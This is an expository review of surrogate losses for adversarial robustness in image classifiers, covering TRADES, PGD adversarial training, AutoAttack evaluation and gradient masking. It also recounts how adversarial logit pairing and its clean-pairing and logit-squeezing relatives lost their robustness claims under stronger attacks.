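# Surrogate losses for adversarial robustness: TRADES, logit pairing and their relatives

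## Robust error, surrogate losses and how robustness is tested

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone makes small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. Image classifiers trained in the ordinary way have almost none. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network to 99.2% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Its accuracy fell to 6.4% when they moved the pixels of each test image one fixed step in the direction that raised the network's loss.

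One response is to keep the network as it is and change the loss, the function that training minimises, so that the network fits the labels and also gives nearly the same output everywhere close to each training image. Researchers have proposed many such losses. Testing whether one works is harder than measuring ordinary accuracy, because it requires searching for inputs that fool the network, and the search can miss them. Several well-known gains in robustness shrank or disappeared under more thorough searches.

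### Errors, logits and losses

A classifier with $K$ classes turns an input $x$ into $K$ raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the logits, and predicts the class with the largest one. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

Multiplying every logit by the same positive number changes the probabilities but not the predicted class, which matters for the attacks discussed later. The logit margin is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit. It is positive when the prediction is right.

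An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within a small fixed limit called epsilon or the perturbation budget, so that the classifier gets it wrong. Most work on images measures the change with the l-infinity norm, under which no pixel value may move by more than epsilon. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, so each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may move by at most 8. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that this is a narrow model of what real attackers do, but argue that a classifier that fails here will almost certainly also fail under more realistic threats.

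Natural error is the share of unmodified test inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and clean accuracy is the share it gets right. Robust error is the share of test inputs for which some allowed perturbation $\delta$ causes a mistake:

$$\text{robust error} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \mathbf{1}\{\text{prediction at } x+\delta \ne y\}\Big]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Robust accuracy is one minus robust error. Robust error is never smaller than natural error, because "no change" is an allowed perturbation. The gap between them is the boundary error, which the TRADES loss penalises separately.

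Two functions recur in nearly every loss. Cross-entropy, $-\ln p_y$, is small when the network gives the true class $y$ a high probability. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution $q$ lies from another distribution $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence between two distributions $p$ and $q$ is zero only when they are equal, and swapping them generally changes its value. Unlike cross-entropy, KL divergence between two outputs of the same network doesn't need a label.

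Suppose a network classifies images into three classes, and the first class is correct. It gives probabilities (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) on a clean image and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) on an adversarially perturbed copy. We can use the natural logarithms of these probabilities as the logits, since each set sums to one and softmax therefore returns the same probabilities. The cross-entropy roughly triples, from $-\ln 0.8 = 0.223$ on the clean image to $-\ln 0.5 = 0.693$ on the perturbed one. But the first class still has the highest probability, so the perturbed copy is not an adversarial example in the strict sense and the error count is unchanged.

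### Why training needs a surrogate

Gradient descent cannot minimise robust error directly, because the error count is a step function of the network's weights. A slight change in the weights usually changes no prediction, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Training therefore minimises a surrogate loss, a differentiable function used in place of the count.

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) explain in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* why replacing the error with a surrogate loss is sound in ordinary training. The surrogate is an upper bound on the error, so minimizing it lowers the maximum possible error. With cross-entropy, for example, a network that misclassifies an input gives the true class a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that input is at least $\ln 2$, about 0.693. The cross-entropy divided by $\ln 2$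 is therefore never below the error count.

Putting cross-entropy in place of the error count inside the formula for robust error gives the baseline for the whole field, PGD adversarial training (PGD-AT), which Mądry and colleagues wrote as a min-max problem over the network's weights $\theta$:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

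Here $f_\theta$ is the network and CE is the cross-entropy. The inner maximisation attacks the current network, and the outer minimisation trains the network as usual on the inputs the attack produces, with their original labels. Danskin's theorem justifies alternating between the two for smooth functions, because the gradient at the worst-case input is then a valid descent direction for the whole problem. Real networks break the theorem's assumptions, since their activation functions have kinks and the attack finds only an approximate maximum. The support for this procedure is therefore mostly empirical. Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training.

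The substitution is flawed on the attacker's side, though. Minimising an upper bound on the error is sound, but maximising the bound need not increase the error itself. Robey and colleagues illustrate this with two possible outputs for a ten-class problem, with their gap parameter set to 0.01. The first output gives the true class 0.11, one other class 0.09 and the remaining eight 0.10 each, so the prediction is right, with a cross-entropy of about 2.21. The second gives the true class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51, so the prediction is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only about 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore picks the first output and misses the adversarial example.

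Their remedy is to have the attacker maximise the margin, which is a wrong class's logit minus the true class's logit, over all wrong classes and all perturbations within the budget. An adversarial example exists exactly when this maximum is positive. The defender still minimises cross-entropy. The guarantee requires the exact maximum, which gradient steps on a deep network may not find, but the argument explains why several of the stronger attacks use margins instead of cross-entropy.

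### Two families of loss

PGD-AT belongs to a family of methods that train the network on worst-case perturbed images paired with their correct labels. They differ in how they weight the examples or in which function of the logits they minimise.

The other family keeps a loss on the clean image and adds a penalty for changes in the output nearby:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} D\big(f_\theta(x),\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

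$D$ measures the difference between two outputs, and $\beta$ sets how much that difference counts. TRADES, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, uses KL divergence for $D$. They explain that the first term raises natural accuracy, while the second pushes the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes, away from the data. The multiplier on the penalty is usually called $\beta$, but notation varies. *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization* (2021) multiplies the penalty by $\lambda$, whereas *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, multiplies it by $1/\lambda$, as the original TRADES paper does.

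The practical difference between the families is that the penalty does not use the label. If a network makes the same confident, wrong prediction for an image and for every image near it, the penalty is zero and only the clean loss corrects the error. Some losses combine the two approaches by training on labelled adversarial examples and adding a penalty. Others replace the inner maximum with a measure of how steep or curved the loss is at the clean image.

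### Projected gradient descent

Both families require an attack during training, and any evaluation requires one afterwards. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which runs as follows under the l-infinity norm.

1. Start from a random point within epsilon of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move every pixel by the step size $\alpha$ in that direction. Under this norm, the sign vector is the direction of steepest ascent.
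4. Clip each pixel so that it lies within epsilon of its original value and inside the valid range for images.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of steps.

In one line, with $\Pi$ for the clipping and $L$ for the loss:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big)$$

A restart repeats the run from a new random point, and the attack succeeds if any run ends in a misclassification. Taking one step from the clean image with $\alpha$ equal to epsilon gives the older fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which produced the 6.4% figure above.

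On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven PGD steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on the 0–255 scale. They used no restarts in training because each image gets a new random start each time it is reused. The network scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Restarts also lower the measured accuracy. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3 on a 0–1 scale, their network kept 93.2% accuracy against 40 steps from one start, 90.4% against 40 steps from each of twenty starts, and 89.3% when each of those twenty runs had 100 steps. A figure such as "50% robust accuracy under PGD" therefore means little without the attack's settings. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps and checking that the attack's success rate doesn't change. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, they expect attacks with full access to the network to converge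 within 100 or 1,000 steps.

Mądry and colleagues had some reason to trust PGD beyond its track record. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that a network that resists PGD would resist every attack that relies only on gradients. However, their evidence came from networks with ordinary or PGD-based training, so it doesn't show that PGD is reliable against a network trained with a loss that changes the shape of the loss surface.

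### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. The loss causes trouble when a network's logits are very large, because the probability of the true class is then so close to 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to exactly zero in computer arithmetic, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying an existing network's logits by a large constant can produce this effect without changing any predictions.

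Their answer was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that leaves the user nothing to tune.

The first, APGD-CE, is PGD on cross-entropy with an automatic step size. It begins with steps of twice epsilon and checks progress at preset iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. It runs for 100 iterations from a single start.

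The second uses the same search with a different objective, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). In its basic form, with $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ for the largest and third-largest logits, this is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The numerator of the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is the logit margin. The denominator cancels any rescaling of the logits, so inflating them no longer makes the gradient vanish. AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which aims at nine wrong classes in turn and runs 100 iterations for each.

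The third is a targeted form of FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), again with nine target classes. It searches for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary, rather than maximising a loss within a fixed budget, and succeeds if that perturbation is within epsilon.

The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's output scores and no gradients. It tries random changes to the image and keeps those that help the attack, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

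Under AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Of the two changes to PGD, the new loss appears to matter more than the automatic step size. Across 43 l-infinity models, the best fixed-step PGD on cross-entropy left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%. The automatic step size lowered this to 54.00%, and switching to the untargeted DLR loss as well lowered it to 48.53%. AutoAttack lowered the reported robust accuracy of all but one of the deterministic defences that Croce and Hein tested, and it has since become the default test. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench, a leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack, as the most widely used benchmark in the field.

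### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

A robust image survives every attack, but an image that is not robust can also survive if the attack misses the perturbation that would have fooled the network. The share of images that survive an attack is therefore at least as large as the true robust accuracy, and usually somewhat larger. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender has to show that no attack works, because an attacker needs only one that does.

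A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a proof that no allowed perturbation changes the prediction, and such proofs are usually infeasible for networks that weren't designed for them. When both bounds exist, they can be close. One MNIST model in Croce and Hein's tests had a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack gave an upper bound of 93.96%. For most of the losses in the CIFAR-10 literature, only an upper bound is available.

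Combining attacks image by image, as AutoAttack does, tightens the bound on robust accuracy and keeps it valid, since any perturbation that fools the network proves a failure, whichever attack found it. But a standard set of attacks can still miss such perturbations. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) took thirteen defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which had already been tested with attacks meant to be tailored to them, and reduced the accuracy of every one with more carefully tailored attacks. AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of unusual designs. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cut the measured robustness of a defence that adds "dummy" output classes from 58.61% to 29.52%.

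### Gradient masking and its signs

The most common reason for a very loose bound is gradient masking, where the network's gradients keep gradient-based attacks from finding adversarial examples that still exist. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences accepted at one 2018 conference relied on it. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They found no sign of masking in PGD-AT, which was also among the nine.

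Many of those defences masked gradients by construction, for example by adding a step that has no derivative or by randomising the input. A training loss adds no such component. It can still lead a network to learn weights that produce huge logits or a jagged loss surface, with the same result and without anyone intending it. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones. An iterative attack should be stronger, so it has probably become stuck.
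- Black-box attacks, which see only the network's outputs, beat white-box attacks, which have its weights and gradients.
- Attacks with an unlimited budget do not reach 100% success.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where gradient-based search finds none.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

An attack that fails even with an unlimited budget is an especially clear sign of a flawed test, because no defence can stay accurate against arbitrarily large changes. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image into the same flat grey, so no classifier can do better than guess. Mądry and colleagues pointed to a paper that nevertheless reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, having tested only against FGSM.

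Carlini and colleagues consider it strong evidence of gradient masking when a gradient-free attack beats a gradient-based one. One CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's tests had a clean accuracy of 81.30%. APGD on cross-entropy reduced it only to 79.67%, while the gradient-free Square Attack reduced it to 47.99% and the full ensemble of attacks to 40.22%. The model's gradients were zero for almost every pixel, and dividing its logits by a constant made ordinary PGD effective.

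A defence can pass all five checks and still obfuscate gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) examined one that passes, a method that injects random noise into the network's layers. On 100 ImageNet classes at a budget of 4/255, one version raised accuracy under ten-step PGD from 50.94% to 60.60%. When they averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.50%, lower than that of the network without noise.

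## Adversarial logit pairing and its failed ImageNet claim

In March 2018 Harini Kannan, Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow proposed adversarial logit pairing (ALP), a loss that draws on both families described above. It trains the network on labelled adversarial examples and penalises differences between the logits for a clean image and those for its perturbed copy. Their main result was a reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet (about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes) against an attacker with full access to the network, up from 1.5% for the best earlier defence. Four months later, in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) used ordinary PGD with more steps to cut the accuracy of a released ALP model to 0.6%.

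### The loss

Each training batch contains clean images and perturbed copies of the same images in equal numbers. For one image $x$ with label $y$, write $z(x)$ for the vector of logits and $x+\delta^*$ for the copy that the attack produces. The loss is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^*),y\big)+\lambda\,\big\|z(x)-z(x+\delta^*)\big\|_2^2$$

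The first two terms are adversarial training with half of the weight moved to clean images. The third is the pairing term, the sum of squared differences between the two sets of logits, weighted by $\lambda$. A typical value of $\lambda$ is 0.5, which Summers and Dinneen (2019) adopted from the original paper for their CIFAR-10 experiments in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*.

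Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow argued that adversarial training leaves out useful information. It perturbs a picture of a cat until the network classifies it as "dog", then trains the network to classify it as "cat" again. Nothing in that procedure links the perturbed picture to the original, so any confident "cat" output is enough. The pairing term adds this link by training the network to give both pictures the same score in every class, not just the same top class. Kannan et al. expected this to favour features that identify the object, such as the position of a cat's ears, over features that a small perturbation can create. They also compared the method to distillation, in which a network learns to reproduce target outputs. In ALP, the outputs on clean and perturbed images act as targets for each other.

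### What the pairing term penalises

In the three-class example from the previous section, the logits are (−0.223, −1.897, −2.996) for the clean image and (−0.693, −0.916, −2.303) for the perturbed copy. The differences are 0.470, −0.981 and −0.693, and their squares are 0.221, 0.962 and 0.480, which add up to 1.66. More than half of the penalty comes from the second class, one of the two wrong ones. Cross-entropy on the perturbed copy depends only on the probability of the true class, so it isn't affected by how the network divides the remaining probability between the two wrong classes.

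The pairing term also changes when the logits shift in ways that do not affect the output. Softmax cancels any shift common to all the logits, so adding 1 to all three logits of the perturbed copy leaves its probabilities at (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), but the penalty rises from 1.66 to 7.07. Lowering the three logits by 0.40 instead reduces the penalty to 1.18. The KL divergence in TRADES ignores such shifts because it compares probabilities.

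Kannan and colleagues knew of this difference and thought it might be an advantage. In their MNIST experiments, ALP did consistently better than virtual adversarial training, an earlier method for learning from unlabelled data that penalises the KL divergence between clean and perturbed outputs. They suggested that this might be because the gradient of the KL divergence can become very small, or because the squared distance pulls both sets of logits towards the same average, which may help learning even though it carries no information about the class.

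A network can also lower the penalty by making all its logits smaller. Halving every logit in the example cuts the pairing term to a quarter, about 0.42, without changing the predicted class. Summers and Dinneen make the effect explicit by expanding the square:

$$\|z(x)-z(x+\delta^*)\|^2=\|z(x)\|^2-2\,z(x)^\top z(x+\delta^*)+\|z(x+\delta^*)\|^2$$

Only the middle term compares the two outputs. The other two penalise large logits whether or not the outputs agree.

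An attack normally lowers the true class's logit and raises the others. The pairing term's gradient counteracts both changes on the perturbed copy, as cross-entropy on that copy already does. It also lowers the true class's logit and raises the others on the clean image, which makes the network less confident on clean images. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments on CIFAR-10, ALP roughly halved the variance of the logits, and a plain penalty on logit size recovered slightly more than half of ALP's gain over adversarial training. Much of the benefit therefore came from smaller logits, which do not by themselves move the decision boundary away from the data.

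### The ImageNet result

The main ImageNet experiments used Inception-v3, a standard image classifier, and a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the usual budget on CIFAR-10. The attacks were targeted, meaning that the attacker tries to make the network predict a particular wrong class, here chosen at random. Researchers often prefer targeted attacks on ImageNet because many of its 1,000 classes are similar, and confusing two breeds of terrier is a much smaller failure than mistaking a terrier for an unrelated object. Accuracy is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly after the attack, so any wrong prediction counts as an error, even if it isn't the attacker's target.

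Against PGD with at most 10 steps, Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy for ALP and 3.9% for their own version of adversarial training without the pairing term. A second network, ResNet-101, reached 30.2% with ALP. Accuracy on clean images was 72%, which they considered a slight loss well worth the gain. They concluded that logit pairing made adversarial training far more effective at this scale. They also warned that they had no proof of robustness and that later attacks might do better than the ones they had tried.

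Adversarial Logit Pairing also reported attacks on other people's models. Those results hold whether or not ALP networks are themselves robust, so a longer attack on ALP does not affect them. Adversarial examples made on one network often fool another, and examples made on ALP networks reduced the accuracy of the leading black-box defence of the time from 66.6% to 47.1%. The claim that ALP is itself a robust defence needed much more evidence, because ten steps of PGD may give only a very loose upper bound on robust accuracy.

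### More steps of the same attack

The official code came out in July 2018, according to the notes to Mosbach and Andriushchenko's *evaluating logit pairing methods* (2018), a code repository from a later study of the same defence. The release included trained models. Engstrom and colleagues attacked one of them, a ResNet-v2-50 for ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, as they state in their code repository, *adversarial logit pairing analysis*.

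They began with the released evaluation code. Increasing the number of PGD steps from the default of 20 to 100 sharply reduced accuracy. They then wrote their own standard PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps, or until it converged. At the original budget of 16/255, with random target classes, the attack made the network predict the target class for 98.6% of images. The network still classified 0.6% correctly and put the remaining 0.8% or so in other wrong classes.

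Engstrom and colleagues also ran untargeted attacks, in which any wrong answer counts as a success, and these reduced the ALP network's accuracy to 0.1%. At this budget, the network was about as easy to fool as an ordinary network with no defence. Kannan and colleagues had not claimed robustness to untargeted attacks, so Engstrom and colleagues did not count this result against the claim.

Engstrom and colleagues tracked the loss during attacks on both networks and found that PGD still succeeded against the ALP network, but generally needed more steps than against the ordinary one. To see why, they plotted the loss around individual test images. Each plot varies the image in two directions at once, the sign of the gradient (the direction of PGD's first step) and a random direction. The loss surface was fairly smooth for the ordinary network, while for the ALP network it was sometimes bumpier,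 and the loss was lower very close to the original image.

A bumpy loss surface slows PGD because each step follows the local slope, which is a poor guide to where the loss is high. An attack that stops after ten steps may not have reached a region of high loss. This is a mild form of gradient masking. The gradients were noisy but still usable, so the attackers needed neither a new loss nor a gradient-free method. The step-doubling check of Carlini and colleagues would have exposed the problem.

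### Criticisms of the objective

Engstrom and colleagues also argued on conceptual grounds that ALP departs in two ways from the min-max problem behind PGD-AT. They did not retrain the network with either difference removed, so their experiments can't show how much each contributed to the failure.

One criticism concerns the loss on clean images. PGD-AT trains only on perturbed images, whereas ALP also fits the unmodified ones. They write the ALP objective with cross-entropy on clean images alone:

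$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\lambda\,D\big(z(x),\,z(x+\delta^*)\big)\Big],\qquad \delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)$$

$D$ is a distance between logits. In this form, only the pairing term in the loss involves the perturbed image, and that term does not use the label.

TRADES also has a clean loss and has held up much better, so the clean loss cannot fully explain ALP's failure. The two methods also differ in their attacks. The TRADES attack maximises the penalty itself, whereas the ALP attack looks for the perturbation that most increases the cross-entropy, and the penalty then measures the distance between logits at that point. Another perturbation within the budget may change the logits more, and the ALP penalty would not account for it.

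The other criticism is that Kannan and colleagues used targeted attacks during training as well as in testing. Instead of raising the loss on the true class, a targeted attack lowers the loss on one chosen wrong class $y_{\text{adv}}$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y_{\text{adv}}\big)$$

The network is then trained on perturbations towards that class, although a perturbation towards a more similar class may be easier to find and more damaging. Kannan and colleagues had justified their choice by citing advice from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner to use targeted attacks on ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues, who included Athalye, replied that the advice was for people trying to break a defence. Forcing a model to predict a chosen class is harder than causing any error, so a defence that resists only targeted attacks has achieved less than one that also resists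 untargeted attacks.

Later evidence partly supports this second criticism. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial training on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of the dataset, gave better robustness with untargeted attacks than with targeted ones. But targeted training doesn't have to fail as badly as the released ALP model did. Another group used it on full ImageNet at the end of 2018, and their model kept substantial accuracy under very long targeted attacks, as described below.

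### The authors' reply

Engstrom and colleagues report that Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow acknowledged the result in private correspondence. The three said that the published figures came from different models, which they had not released and were investigating.

The reply matters because the released network differed in both architecture and training from the published Inception-v3 behind the 27.9% figure. Mosbach and colleagues point out that Engstrom and colleagues tested a model trained with ALP on clean examples only, while the ALP paper mainly recommended batches of half clean and half adversarial images. This explains why the formula in the critique has no cross-entropy on perturbed images. Strictly speaking, the attack refuted the robustness claim only for the released model and did not test the recommended recipe.

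Even so, there was little reason to believe the published number, because it came from an attack of at most ten steps, and more steps had removed nearly all the robustness of a closely related model. Outsiders could not repeat the test on the original networks because they had no access to them. Mosbach and colleagues then attacked a second released model, which Kannan and colleagues had trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet. Its accuracy under targeted attack was 31.8% with 10 steps, 10.0% with 400 larger steps, and 3.6% when they repeated the longer attack from 100 random starting points. They also trained networks with the recommended half-and-half recipe on smaller datasets, where ALP added at most about four percentage points to the same training without it.

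### What became of the paper

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, cite the ALP paper as a NeurIPS 2018 paper, but it is not among the 1,009 papers listed in ML Anthology's *NeurIPS 2018*. Summers and Dinneen still cited it as a preprint in 2019. They accepted that ALP was not robust on ImageNet, but noted that nobody had refuted its smaller gains on other datasets.

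Kurakin and Goodfellow, two of ALP's three authors, later wrote the 2019 evaluation guidelines with Carlini, Athalye (one of ALP's critics) and other colleagues. The guidelines cite both re-evaluations of logit pairing in a list of work showing that proposed defences had been tested incorrectly or incompletely. They also warn that running existing attacks with default settings is not enough, because researchers tuned those settings against earlier defences. This describes what went wrong with ALP fairly well, though the guidelines do not single it out.

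Later results also contradicted the other half of the original claim, that adversarial training alone achieves almost nothing on ImageNet. Xie and colleagues trained networks on adversarial images alone, with no pairing term, and tested them with the same budget and random target classes. A ResNet-101 kept 49.7% accuracy against 10 steps of PGD, compared with the 30.2% that Kannan and colleagues had reported for a ResNet-101 with ALP. The larger ResNet-152 kept 52.5% against 10 steps and 39.2% against 2,000. The denoising layers, the main subject of their paper, added only about three points to the ResNet-152 figures.

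The table compares these results, which all use targeted attacks at 16/255. The networks and image sizes differ, so small gaps between rows mean little.

| Network and data | Training | Accuracy, 10 steps | Accuracy, longest attack | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | ALP (unreleased model) | 27.9% | not reported | Kannan and colleagues |
| ResNet-v2-50, ImageNet at 64×64 pixels | ALP on clean images | not reported | 0.6% (up to 1,000 steps) | Engstrom and colleagues |
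| ResNet-v2-50, Tiny ImageNet | ALP on clean images, fine-tuned | 31.8% | 3.6% (400 steps, 100 starts) | Mosbach and colleagues |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | PGD-AT | 52.5% | 39.2% (2,000 steps) | Xie and colleagues |

Even the adversarially trained ResNet-152 lost 13 points of accuracy when the attack was extended from 10 to 2,000 steps, so ten steps were too few to measure any of these networks' robustness reliably. But its accuracy levelled off far above zero between 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

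Xie and colleagues attribute their strong baseline to a successful implementation of adversarial training. It took a lot of computation, with 30 attack steps per weight update and 128 graphics processors running for about 38 hours to train the ResNet-101 and 52 hours for the ResNet-152. They caution that the comparison with ALP is between whole systems, and they did not test which difference mattered most. The 3.9% that Kannan and colleagues measured for adversarial training was therefore a poor guide to what the method could do on ImageNet, and it made the gain from logit pairing look larger than it would have against a stronger baseline.

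## Clean logit pairing, logit squeezing and what larger attacks left of them

The paper that introduced ALP also proposed two defences that need far less computation than adversarial training because they use no adversarial examples. Clean logit pairing (CLP) penalises differences between the logits of random pairs of unmodified images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. On small datasets, both seemed to be almost as effective as adversarial training. Later the same year, attacks by Mosbach and colleagues cut the accuracy of networks trained in these ways to 5% or less. Label smoothing, an older technique with a similar effect on logits, subsequently gained and then lost credibility as a defence.

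### The two losses

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, began with clean pairing as a control experiment. They wanted to separate the effect of the pairing term from the effect of pairing each image with its own perturbed copy, so they paired clean images at random instead. For a batch of $m$ images, the loss is

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\lambda\,\frac2m\sum_{i=1}^{m/2}\big\|z(x_i)-z(x_{i+m/2})\big\|_2^2$$

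The two images in a pair usually belong to different classes, so the two terms conflict. Suppose the network gives a cat the logits (2, 0, 0) and a dog (0, 2, 0). The squared distance between them is 8, and it could reach zero only if the network gave both images the same logits and so couldn't tell them apart. As with ALP, shrinking the logits lowers the penalty with less harm to classification. Halving them cuts the penalty to 2 and keeps both predictions, though the probability of the correct class drops from 0.79 to 0.58.

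To their surprise, the control did well against PGD. They suspected that the network was learning smaller logits and becoming less overconfident, and tested this by penalising the size of the logits directly:

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\|z(x)\|_2^2$$

This is logit squeezing. (Some versions don't square the norm.) It is closely related to clean pairing, because for two images drawn independently

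$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z-z'\|^2=2\big(\mathbb{E}\,\|z\|^2-\|\mathbb{E}\,z\|^2\big)$$

Clean pairing therefore penalises the variance of the logits across the dataset, and squeezing penalises their average squared size.

Both methods also add Gaussian noise to the training images, but not to the test images. On MNIST, noise without either penalty raised accuracy under PGD from nearly zero to about 25%.

### The appeal of a free defence

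Adversarial training with $k$ attack steps takes roughly $k$ times as long as ordinary training, because each step needs a full backward pass through the network. The computation that clean pairing adds depends only on the number of logits, which is ten per image on MNIST. Kannan and colleagues hoped clean pairing would lead to defences that are "essentially free".

The reported results were encouraging. On MNIST, squeezing kept 86.4% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, clean pairing kept 39.1% under a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 12/255, compared with 44.4% for adversarial training. Both methods slightly outperformed adversarial training when the attacker had to compute the perturbations on a different network. A defence that does relatively better against such attackers than against those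 with full access gives no particular cause for alarm under the warning signs described earlier.

### A wider search

Kannan and colleagues had not released any CLP or squeezing models, so Mosbach and colleagues trained their own, with Gaussian noise, and published them. They tested each on 1,000 random test images, with budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10, which is twice the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

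They still used PGD, but first tuned its step size and number of steps with a grid search. On MNIST the default was 40 steps of 2.55 on the 0–255 scale, but far larger steps worked better. They settled on 200 steps of 50, each almost two thirds of the budget of 76.5. They then repeated the attack from up to 10,000 random starting points per image.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Default PGD | Tuned PGD, one start | Tuned PGD, many starts |
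|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, squeezing | 98.8% | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, clean pairing | 98.8% | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, PGD-AT | 98.9% | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, squeezing | 81.7% | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, clean pairing | 73.9% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-AT | 65.7% | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

The last column uses 10,000 starts on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, tuning the attack and adding restarts each removed around 30 points from clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, while adversarial training lost only about seven points in total. The CIFAR-10 comparison is less clear because adversarial training also kept little accuracy at such a large budget. Still, logit squeezing scored 11 points higher than adversarial training under the default attack and lower under the stronger one.

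One weakness of the study is that its retrained squeezing model scored 70.6% on MNIST under the default attack, compared with 86.4% in the original paper, so the two groups' models evidently differed. But the higher original score seems unlikely to reflect real robustness, given how far the retrained model's score fell under larger attacks.

Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found surfaces with many local maxima, where PGD can get stuck. This may explain why so many restarts were necessary. They also recorded the final loss of all 10,000 runs on single images. A loss above $-\ln 0.1$, about 2.30, guarantees a misclassification on MNIST, because the true class then has a probability below 0.1 and at least one of the other nine must have a higher one. For some images, PGD reached that level only from favourable starting points.

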